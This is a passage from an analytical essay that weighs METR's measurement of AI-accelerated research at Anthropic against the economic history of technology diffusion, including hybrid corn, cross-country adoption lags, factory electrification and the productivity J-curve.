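A doubled pace also does not show that λ exceeds β, because better tools could double the pace of research once and leave it there. The loop feeds itself only if faster research produces better models that raise the pace again, and METR has measured only one change of pace. It saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it warns of a significant risk that the acceleration will increase. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its current view.

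#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence, which they did. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Some of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR's own staff disagreed about it.

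Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. This is a reasonable motive, but outsiders cannot check whether METR gave the right weight to computing power or ideas from human researchers. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the public saw its progress, because it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. METR does not accept payment from AI companies, although KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that they give it access to their models and free use of them for its research.

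The company's own public estimates had been lower. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold, though still large. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. This does not contradict METR's estimate, which uses data up to October and was unfinished when Anthropic published its finding.

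The difference between "almost 2" and "about 2" is much smaller than the uncertainty, but a factor of 2 matters to Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, said that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed by the time the study came out.

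### From research tasks to research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also reported that the share of its AI research led by Claude had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude works under human supervision even when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. Naam points out that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none of them autonomously. Extrapolating from a few months of data, Benjamin Todd concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, the remaining tasks may be harder to hand over than those Claude already leads.

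Naam's figures on autonomous work are compatible with METR's, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still double a team's pace. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people with research and seldom does it alone. But the equation's strongest results assume that AI supplies all the effort. As long as people have to choose the questions or rescue failed projects, R cannot grow in proportion to S, however fast the AI works.

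Dwarkesh Patel expects that limit to disappear soon. In the passages Noahpinion quotes, he compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that models have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever a computer can check the answer and an AI can practise thousands of times. AI research has the same property, because a new training method either improves a model's score or doesn't. He adds that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and would not stop at night or on weekends, so each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

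The comparison is strongest for small experiments with a clear score. A proof can be checked in the time it takes to read it, but a new way of training large models may have to be tried on a large model, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so practising thousands of times would be very expensive. Fifty times as much work would not bring 50 times as much progress unless experiments kept pace. In the equation, a 50-fold increase in labour raises the growth rate only about fourfold if λ is 0.7 and α is one half.

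Narayanan objects that automating the tasks in a research process is different from automating the whole process. Suppose a team of researchers runs ten experiments a month, and an AI lets it run a hundred. If the team has only ten good questions, the other ninety experiments will mostly test small variations on them. Someone still has to notice that a surprising result is an error in the data, or that the whole approach has stopped working. The team could publish ten times as many papers and learn only a little more. Narayanan therefore distinguishes research output from scientific progress, and warns that increasing output need not increase progress.

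Anthropic's own account supports part of this objection. It wrote in June 2026 that Claude was good at running experiments someone had specified but weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. McCandlish takes METR's report to mean that AI by itself cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. METR also found that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed for them, which suggests the same limitation.

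But the objection applies less to METR's central measurement than to lines of code or staff polls. METR found that the models Anthropic's research produced were improving faster, which is closer to a measure of progress than of output. It remains uncertain whether better scores on well-specified tasks bring equal gains in the judgement an AI would need to run the whole process.

Superintelligence could arrive soon even without runaway self-improvement. Noahpinion argues that at its present steady rate of progress, AI would become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and that whether self-improvement runs away matters less than people think. Weak self-improvement is therefore not enough reason to expect superintelligence to take decades. Ordinary progress would also have to slow down or fail to carry over to work that is hard to check.

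## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly partly because earlier technologies of comparable importance took decades. Economists have estimated such delays for technologies from the past two centuries, and the averages range from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 130 years for spinning machinery. The expected delay for AI therefore depends heavily on which technology someone compares it to, and also on whether they measure until a technology first arrives or until people use it heavily.

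### The S-shaped curve

The simplest way to measure diffusion is to count the share of possible users who have adopted a technology. Over time this share usually traces an S. A few people adopt early, then many do so in quick succession, and growth flattens when hardly anyone is left to join. The standard equation for this shape is the logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share that has adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually adopt. The constant a moves the whole curve earlier or later, and b sets how fast it rises.

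The time it takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling depends only on b. Rearranging the equation gives

a + bt = ln(P / (K − P))

At 10% of the ceiling, P / (K − P) is 1/9, and its natural logarithm is −2.2. At 90%, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is +2.2. So a + bt has to rise by 4.4, which takes 4.4/b years. If b is 0.44, going from 10% to 90% takes ten years, and if b is 0.88, it takes five.

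While adoption is low, the curve looks almost the same as exponential growth at rate b. Early data can therefore show that a technology is spreading quickly, but not where it will stop. Two products might both double their users every year at first, then level off at very different shares of the population, such as 15% and 95%.

### Hybrid corn

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid seed across 31 American states. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and it yields about 15 to 20% more than the varieties it replaced. The table applies the formula above to his estimates for five states.

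| State | Year it reached 10% of its ceiling | b | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Ohio | 1937 | 0.69 | 6.4 | 100% |
| New York | 1939 | 0.36 | 12.2 | 95% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 | 80% |

The curve fits Iowa closely. It gives 5% of the acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940, and the true figures were 6% and 90%.

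Most of the wait for hybrid corn was due to the time it took to develop suitable seed, not to farmers. The botanist George Shull suggested crossing inbred lines in 1908, but the seed would have been very expensive and the wrong size for ordinary planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones proposed crossing two of the resulting hybrids, which solved both problems. Breeders then had to develop separate hybrids for each region, because a plant suited to Iowa's growing season might fail in Alabama. Iowa reached 10% of its ceiling about 18 years after Jones's proposal, and Alabama after about 30. Satisfactory hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so Griliches thought it made no sense to blame southern farmers for the delay before then. He called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Similarly, someone may have to adapt a general-purpose AI model to each kind of work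 before anyone there has a reason to adopt it.

Once good seed was on sale, how fast farmers adopted it depended mainly on profit. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explains that hybrid seed raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so farmers with more land and higher yields gained more bushels. A 15% improvement gives a farmer with 60 acres of corn at 50 bushels an acre another 450 bushels a year. A farmer with 10 acres at 20 bushels an acre gains only 30. The first farmer also finds out sooner whether the new seed is better, because a large difference takes fewer trials to notice. Profit also helped to explain the ceilings on adoption. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land, and its share levelled off at about 30 to 60%.

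Individual farmers also switched to hybrid corn gradually. Almost none planted only hybrid seed in the first year they tried it, so a count of everyone who had tried it would have overstated how widely it was planted.

*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) tested a similar model on twelve innovations in four industries: coal, iron and steel, brewing, and railways. Unlike hybrid corn, most of these innovations required expensive new equipment, such as diesel locomotives. More profitable innovations spread faster, and those that needed a larger initial investment spread more slowly. On average, it took five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation.

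These findings do not support a standard waiting time for every technology. A firm should adopt a superintelligent system sooner if it is worth far more to the firm than a 15% better harvest was to a farmer, but the investment would slow adoption if using the system meant replacing factories or retraining most of the staff. The logistic curve cannot be used to weigh these effects against each other because, as Griliches acknowledged when he looked back on his early work, it treats time as external to the model, so the speed of adoption has to be estimated afterwards.

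The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates people who adopt independently from people who imitate others. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.5, only about 1% of eventual adopters join in the first year, when there is hardly anyone to imitate. Once half have joined, the rest are adopting at a rate of 26% a year. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, argue that models of this kind suit AI poorly because AI develops alongside other technologies that enlarge its market. In their model, the ceiling on adoption rises as related technologies improve.

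### Average delays across countries

Corn spread within one country that had research stations, seed companies and a farm press. To study the whole world, economists use a different measure, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) finds an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Its technologies include ships, railways, steel, fertiliser, heart surgery and the internet.

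They plot how much of a technology each country uses, relative to the size of its economy, and find that the curves have much the same shape everywhere. The curve is further to the right for countries where the technology arrived later, and lower for countries that use it less, even long after it arrived. Use grows steeply at first and then settles into a steadier trend, so they can estimate from the bend in the curve how long ago the technology arrived, without a record of the first telephone or tractor in every country.

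The table gives their estimates for a few technologies. The last column compares the depth of use in the average country with the depth in Western countries, a group that includes Japan.

| Technology and year of invention | Average lag (years) | Lag in the quickest tenth of countries | Depth of use compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships (1788) | 110 | 21 or less | 75% |
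| Telephone (1876) | 49 | 4 or less | 34% |
| Electricity (1882) | 47 | 16 or less | 48% |
| Cars (1885) | 36 | 6 or less | 27% |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 | 11 or less | 55% |
| Mobile phones (1973) | 14 | 11 or less | 48% |
| Internet (1983) | 6 | 3 or less | 47% |

Two-thirds of the data behind the 42-year average come from countries in the poorest third of the world, so the average mostly measures how long poor countries waited for technologies that rich ones already had. The quickest countries, where cars arrived within about six years and the telephone within four, are a better guide to when superintelligence would transform the United States.

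But after a technology arrives in a country, it still has to spread within it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after cities had it. The first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American homes to have one. The adoption lag of the United States includes neither delay. For a rich country, the 42-year average overstates the wait for a technology to arrive and leaves out the time it takes to become common.

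### Why depth lagged behind arrival

Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they received new technologies, but fell further behind in how much they used each new invention. Comin and Mestieri find that the average country outside the West uses a technology about 47% as intensively as Western countries do, after adjusting for income.

The ratio of average income in Western countries to average income elsewhere grew from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, changes in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of that increase. The late arrival of technologies was a significant cause of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while their limited use after arrival accounts for it in the twentieth.

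They do not establish why use stayed shallow. Their model allows for taxes on particular equipment, interest groups that persuade governments to restrict a technology, and missing complements. For example, a country can import a few thousand cars in one year, but drivers will not rely on them until it has roads, fuel stations and mechanics. Poor access to credit could have the same effect, because a firm that can afford one tractor may be unable to borrow for ten. The data show that such obstacles together lasted for decades, but not how much each one mattered.

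Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The formula 4.4/b can estimate how long it takes for 90% of eventual adopters to acquire a computer, but not how long it takes for them to do most of their work on one. They also found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925. Even so, Comin and Mestieri find a substantial gap between countries in the long run.

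Firms within a country follow a similar progression, according to Appel and colleagues, who cite work by Kalyani, Bloom and co-authors. Firms first adopt important technologies for a narrow set of tasks and only later for more general purposes. Early use also tends to be concentrated in a few regions. Appel and colleagues see the same pattern in AI, with coding making up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the recent growth in the use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise came from firms that had already adopted it. These firms still had much room to increase their use when they signed the contract.

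Differences between countries are an imperfect guide to differences between firms. A bank in Frankfurt already has roads, electricity and access to credit. AI use could deepen much faster in rich countries than the historical average implies if poor infrastructure caused most of the gap in depth. If the cause was the difficulty of changing established organisations, rich countries have that problem too.

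### When the clock starts

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the earlier work to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, found an average lag of 41 years. It uses the same method and much of the same data as the earlier work, so it does not independently confirm the earlier averages. But the technologies it added show how much the lag depends on the date of invention.

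They date the electric car to 1973, when General Motors developed an urban prototype, and estimate an average lag of 37 years. They date solar power to the silicon cell of 1954 and estimate a lag of 56 years. Both lags end in about 2010. For most of that time, batteries and solar panels were too expensive to compete. As with hybrid corn before the 1930s, most of the lag was the time engineers took to make something worth adopting, and slow institutions played a smaller part. If they had counted from the first affordable electric car, the lag would have been a few years.

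AI has several possible starting dates, and adding the 42-year average to each gives a different result. Researchers named the field in 1956, which gives 1998. The neural network design behind today's language models dates from 2017, which gives 2059. ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2064. None of these results is a sensible forecast, but people who cite the average have to choose one of these starting dates or explain why another is better.

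For superintelligence, the delay is most naturally measured from the day a working system exists. That system might count as a new technology with its own delay, or as a better version of one that people already use. Comin and Mestieri treat a technology as a series of increasingly productive versions, so a country with old telephones does not have to start again when better ones appear. A firm that already sends work to an AI model could get a far more capable one overnight through the same account. Its staff would still have to decide what to hand over to the new system, and they might trust it no more than the old one. But some of the time they needed to learn to use AI would already have passed, which favours a shorter delay after the breakthrough.

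### Whether the delays are disappearing

Adoption lags have fallen steeply. Fink and colleagues estimate that the worldwide lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented. If that trend continued, a technology invented in 2022 would have a lag of about eight years. In their summary, the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. That may understate the fall, because the only two technologies in their list from after 2000, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years.

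The decline has been even faster since 1990, at 5.7% for each later year of invention, but this estimate is based on 2G, 3G and 4G, successive generations of mobile networks that could each build on the towers, companies and customers of the one before. Three versions of one technology are too few to establish a general law, but they suggest that technologies spread fastest when they can use equipment already in place. AI has that advantage, since most people reach it through computers and phones they already own. Appel and colleagues report that AI took two years to reach a level of adoption in the United States that took the internet about five.

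For chatbots, the adoption lag is largely over. By August 2025, Appel and colleagues could compare the use of Claude in more than 150 countries, when the product was only about two years old. On this measure, the analogy with electricity has already failed. Any argument for a delay of decades now has to depend on how long it takes to move from occasional use to heavy reliance.

The evidence on how intensively countries use new technologies is less clear, but quick arrival has not reliably led to intensive use. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries use recent mobile networks at least as intensively as rich ones, with 4G at 135% of the rich-country level. That would reverse the historical pattern, but their data for 2G, 3G and 4G count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The method also adjusts for national income, so a poor country with a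 signal everywhere scores high even if few people can afford much data. The same method still finds a large gap for the internet, where intensity of use in the average country is 44% of the rich-country level.

### Which technologies economists study

A forecast can change by decades depending on which earlier technology is used for comparison. The average lag was 47 years for electricity and 6 years for the internet. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning they are useful in most industries and prompt further inventions in each.

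The large studies reduce this problem by averaging over many technologies, but they don't remove it. Comin and Mestieri started with a database of 104 technologies and kept the 25 with good records from rich and poor countries and from the early years of use. They assume these are representative of everything invented over the period. But governments tend to start counting a technology once it matters, so inventions that never caught on are missing. If they were included, the typical invention would appear to spread more slowly or not at all.

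This bias matters less for superintelligence than it seems. The dispute is about how quickly a superintelligent system would spread if it worked and was useful, so the fair comparison is with other technologies that succeeded. Anyone who doubts AI will prove useful should give more weight to the missing failures.

Another bias makes technology appear to spread more slowly than it does. The databases consist largely of things that statisticians can count, such as tonnes of steel, tractors and telephone lines, and someone has to manufacture, ship and pay for each unit. When a search engine improves its ranking method, all its users get the improvement at once, and national statistics don't record it. Use of OpenAI's "thinking" models rose suddenly in a similar way when ChatGPT began to select them automatically. Because the databases contain few such cases, their averages may be a poor guide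 to how fast software spreads.

Hybrid corn is the best-known example, and Sutch writes in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that every economist knows the story and every graduate programme teaches it. But hybrid corn was unusually easy to try. A farmer could plant one field using the machinery he already had, see the result at harvest and return to his old seed the next spring. An office worker who tries a chatbot is in a similar position. A hospital that wants AI to run its admissions is more like one of Mansfield's railways buying diesel locomotives, because the decision is expensive and hard to reverse. Hybrid corn may therefore be a good model for the first stage of AI adoption but a poor one for later stages.

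### When diffusion was fast

Some technologies have spread widely within a few years. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and by 2013 a majority of American adults owned a smartphone. Most of them already had a mobile phone and a contract and replaced their handsets every few years, so switching required little more than choosing a different model. But smartphones had been on sale since the 1990s, and counting from then, they took about three times as long to reach a majority.

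Covid-19 vaccines spread even faster. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, regulators authorised the first vaccines in December, and health services had given billions of doses by the end of 2021. Governments paid for doses before the trials had finished and protected manufacturers from many lawsuits. Regulators reviewed results as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application. This is strong evidence that the usual pace of law and medicine is not fixed. But the fastest of these vaccines relied on about three decades of earlier research into messenger RNA. Supply was also very uneven, and most people in Africa had not had a first dose when rich countries were already giving third ones.

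During the Second World War, American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and converted their factories to make aircraft, tanks and engines. American aircraft production rose from a few thousand in 1939 to more than 90,000 in 1944. The government was the main buyer, decided who received steel and rubber, and banned the production of civilian cars. Even so, Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, took about three years from the start of construction to reach full output.

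In both emergencies, a single buyer had enough money and authority to override the usual obstacles, and success was easy to recognise. A government that believed a rival was about to gain a military advantage from superintelligence might act the same way. The AI Futures Project is thinking of this kind of user when it argues that large effects could come before most institutions adopt AI. The wartime precedent is much less useful for predicting what insurers, schools or building firms would do, because nobody can order all of them to convert at once, and few would agree on what counted as success.

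## Why firms must reorganise before a new technology pays

A new technology may be of little use to a factory owner until he rebuilds his factory, and in peacetime he rebuilds a working factory only if he expects to earn back the cost. Complementary investment is economists' term for the spending on new processes, skills, equipment and organisation that a technology needs before it pays. Their standard example is the electric motor. American manufacturers could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but electric power did little for their productivity until the 1920s.

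### From one steam engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. According to History News Network, owners stacked several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, so a half-finished part might travel up and down the building several times.

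At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. This could save fuel, but the work still took the same route through the building. Others adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that firms often just added these motors to the equipment they already had.

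The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Wires can go almost anywhere, so owners could arrange machines in the order the work required. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts, so builders could make the buildings lighter and put everything on one floor. A manager could also stop one department for repairs while the rest kept running. The same equipment produced more each day. In the 1920s, the capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 industry groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

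The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He reports that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. The table shows how slowly electric power spread through factories. Its first three figures come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000), and the last two from David and Wright.

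| Year | Electric share of the power driving American factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, it grew by 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. After ten years, a factory gets 2% more output from the same inputs at the first rate and 68% more at the second. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something most manufacturers had in common. David found that the surge was strongly associated with the spread of motors on individual machines.

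Owners had good reasons to wait. A new factory had to earn back the cost of its building and machines, while an old one, already paid for, only had to cover its running costs. David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), also argues that architects and engineers had to work out the new design for many kinds of factory in many places before enough people knew how to build one.

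The productivity surge from electricity began within about five years of cheap power arriving. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, and David and Wright think the First World War may have delayed investment in new plants. The usual claim that electricity took 40 years to pay counts from Edison's first generating stations in 1881, so it overstates how long owners took to reorganise. This makes electricity a much less discouraging precedent for AI, which is already cheap for most office tasks.

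Electrification was also not the only cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and laws in the early 1920s kept it low. After 1920, industrial workers' inflation-adjusted hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. British factories had similar electrification and wage rises, but their total factor productivity growth rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, so electrification alone can't explain the American figure.

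### Each industry has its own inventions to make

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg generalised from cases like this one in their account of general-purpose technologies. In a passage that David and Wright quote, they describe such technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". A better motor makes it worthwhile to invent a better loom or printing press, and each of those inventions creates more demand for motors. But a loom maker may wait for cheaper motors while the motor maker waits for more looms, and neither earns the full value its work creates for the other. Progress can therefore be slow even when everyone would gain from speeding it up.

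Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not prove that it will follow the same course. David and Wright worry that the term is applied too freely by economists, whose lists include lasers and the factory system. But AI clearly does need further invention. An insurer with a model that can read a contract must still work out which claims to settle without a human signature, and how to find the mistakes afterwards.

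In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology when it has many people who can adapt it to ordinary industries, even if other countries lead in inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine-made, interchangeable parts through more of its industry. In the 1980s, Japan challenged American firms in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States had many more software engineers and used computers more widely across its economy.

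The history of electrification supports him in part. American employers could hire many high-school graduates, who were literate and numerate enough to keep learning new routines. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline and no comparable system of technical schooling had replaced them. Japan borrowed its electrical technology entirely from abroad, and by 1930 its factories had electrified further than American ones. Many small Japanese workshops had never owned a steam engine, so they had less to replace.

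If Ding is right, the country that builds the first superintelligent system may not be the first whose economy it transforms. His cases concern economic power that countries accumulated over decades through many firms. They are less relevant if one laboratory or army could gain decisive power by using the system, the possibility that worries the AI Futures Project.

Japan and Britain also show that late adopters can move quickly. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Late adopters could copy methods that American firms had spent years working out. So even if the first firms take a long time to reorganise around AI, the rest may take less.

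### The computer puzzle

Computers seemed to repeat the early history of the motor. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Businesses bought computers in large numbers for much of the second period. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

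David described three explanations that economists had proposed. The statistics might have missed real improvements, such as telephone lines that let people book a flight at any hour. Computers might have been less useful than their admirers thought, or too small a part of business equipment to matter yet. David preferred the third explanation, that firms were still in a long transition. By his figures, computers supplied about 14% of the services that businesses got from their equipment in 1990, up from around half a percent in 1979. He compared the American economy of the late 1980s to factories at the beginning of the twentieth century, when electrification had barely started.

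He also thought personal computers had drawn effort away from reorganisation. In the 1970s, companies sold machines for particular jobs, such as producing contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose computers replaced these machines in the 1980s because buyers found them more flexible. Staff used them to make better-looking reports, or as expensive terminals for the company's central computer. Offices started with the uses that required the least organisational change, so work still passed through the same departments in the same order. Someone also had to help staff use the computers.

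American productivity growth rose after 1995, which made David look prescient, but the boom lasted only about a decade. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculate that US output would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. By contrast, David and Wright treat the surge of the 1920s as the start of an era of fast growth that continued into the 1970s. Anyone who counts the 1990s boom as a delayed gain from computers has to explain why it was so short. David and Wright wrote that, judging by history, it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but that history did not guarantee a surge.

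### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why productivity figures can fall while firms are building something valuable. When a company pays people to make a machine, the national accounts record the machine as output. If the company instead pays them to redesign how work moves through the office, the accounts usually record their hours but not the new process, which economists call an intangible asset (something that helps a firm produce more but has no physical form).

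Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who each bring in $100,000 of sales a year. It buys an AI system and assigns some of them to redesign how it handles claims. For every ten people who spend a year on the redesign, each employee doing ordinary work brings in $2,000 more a year from the next year on. The last column shows sales plus the value of the new processes, measured at their cost of $100,000 per person-year.

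| Year | Employees on the redesign | Sales | Sales per employee | Sales plus new processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.00 million | $100,000 | $10.00 million |
| 2 | 10 | $9.00 million | $90,000 | $10.00 million |
| 3 | 10 | $9.18 million | $91,800 | $10.18 million |
| 4 | 5 | $9.88 million | $98,800 | $10.38 million |
| 5 | 0 | $10.50 million | $105,000 | $10.50 million |

Sales per employee fall by 10% in the second year, then grow by 2%, 7.6% and 6.3%. On a graph they form a rough J, dipping and then rising above the starting point. If we count the new processes as part of output, output never falls and grows by at most 2% a year. The firm loses $1.94 million of sales during the redesign and gains $500,000 a year afterwards, so it is not ahead until the eighth year.

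The late rise in measured productivity is misleading too. The insurer has put $2.5 million into new processes and earns an extra $500,000 a year, a return of 20%. If that is the normal return on such a risky investment, the firm has more capital but is no better at turning labour and capital into output. Its measured total factor productivity rises only because the new processes are not counted as capital.

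For a whole economy, the formula for the error is

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (m − 1) × s × (g_I − g_K)

In this formula, m is the total value that firms create for each dollar of recorded investment in the technology, including the hidden assets, s is the share of output that goes into this recorded investment, g_I is the investment's growth rate, and g_K is the growth rate of the economy's capital. If m is 10, s is 2%, g_I is 12% a year and g_K is 7% a year, official figures understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.9 percentage points a year. If investment growth slows to 7%, the error disappears, even if firms are still spending heavily. If it falls below 7%, official figures overstate productivity growth.

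This explains why research and development, on which firms have spent steadily for decades, hardly affects the official figures, while software does. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that, with intangible assets related to computers and software included, US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official measure at the end of 2017, up from 11.3% higher at the end of 2004. Software accounts for most of the gap. In slides on the same work, *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) gives 12.4% for software in 2016 and describes the first half of the hardware J-curve as complete. The effects of AI were still small, though growing.

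The J-curve does not explain the slow productivity growth since 2004. The gap between corrected and official productivity widens from 11.3% to 15.9% in 13 years, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while official growth had fallen by about 1.2 points. The correction also raises growth before 2004, and in the 2018 draft the slowdown was slightly larger in the corrected figures than in the official ones.

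The estimates also depend on share prices. When a firm's market value exceeds its recorded assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the difference largely to hidden assets. They lacked the company data to do this directly for computers and software, so they based their values of m on an older study, which found that each dollar of computer investment was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. If investors overvalue firms, this method overstates the firms' hidden assets, so it is a poor way to find out whether an investment boom will pay off.

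### Telling a slow start from a weak technology

If the insurer's redesign had failed, its third-year sales would have been $9.00 million instead of $9.18 million, a 2% difference that an outsider could easily miss. The J-curve predicts flat or falling productivity for a technology with a great future, but we would see the same if the technology did very little. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, find the same ambiguity in AI investment. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution but that investors have overpriced parts of it, and point out that the internet transformed the economy even though investors had paid far too much for many internet companies.

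The two explanations predict different behaviour inside firms. A J-curve requires firms to spend time and money on reorganising, which includes running training courses, introducing new software and temporarily taking staff off their ordinary work. If productivity is flat and firms are doing little of this, they are not at the bottom of a J-curve. The 2018 paper proposes a similar test, under which a technology does not yet count as general-purpose if it prompts no significant intangible investment.

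Comparisons between firms that bought the same technology are more informative than national statistics. If firms must reorganise to benefit from AI, those that redesigned their work should eventually do better than those that only bought licences, whereas if AI is of little use, the redesign should make no difference. Well-managed firms might do better anyway, so the best evidence would come from a company that reorganises randomly chosen branches first and compares them with the others.

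Early adopters should also benefit first. If the firms that started in 2024 finish reorganising and still show no gain several years later, the theory of delayed benefits will have failed for them. Its supporters need to name a date in advance, because otherwise they can explain any disappointing figure by saying the investment is unfinished. By the end of the 1920s, it was clear that the industries that electrified most had the largest gains in output per unit of capital, and the relationship became stronger over time.

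AI adoption has some of the features the theory predicts. Chatterji and colleagues find that American public companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise tend to spend more on research and on sales and administration than those that don't, which suggests that they had already invested in know-how and organisation. However, adopters are larger and more valuable, and such companies may buy most new technologies early. Use among existing customers grew about fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026, which is good evidence that their staff find it useful, but not that the firms have reorganised. The most common uses, including writing and summarising, resemble what offices first did with personal computers.

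New companies have no old departments to reorganise. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Koning, which found that startups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, have fewer layers of management and employ a larger share of engineers. If these startups begin to take customers from established firms across many industries, that would be strong evidence that the established firms are held back by how they are organised.

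### Reorganising around software

AI avoids several of the obstacles that delayed the electric motor. A company that buys access over the internet doesn't have to scrap a building, wait for a local power station or borrow money for machines. Software firms can also turn one customer's successful redesign into a product and sell it to other firms, which spreads a method faster than training a generation of factory architects.

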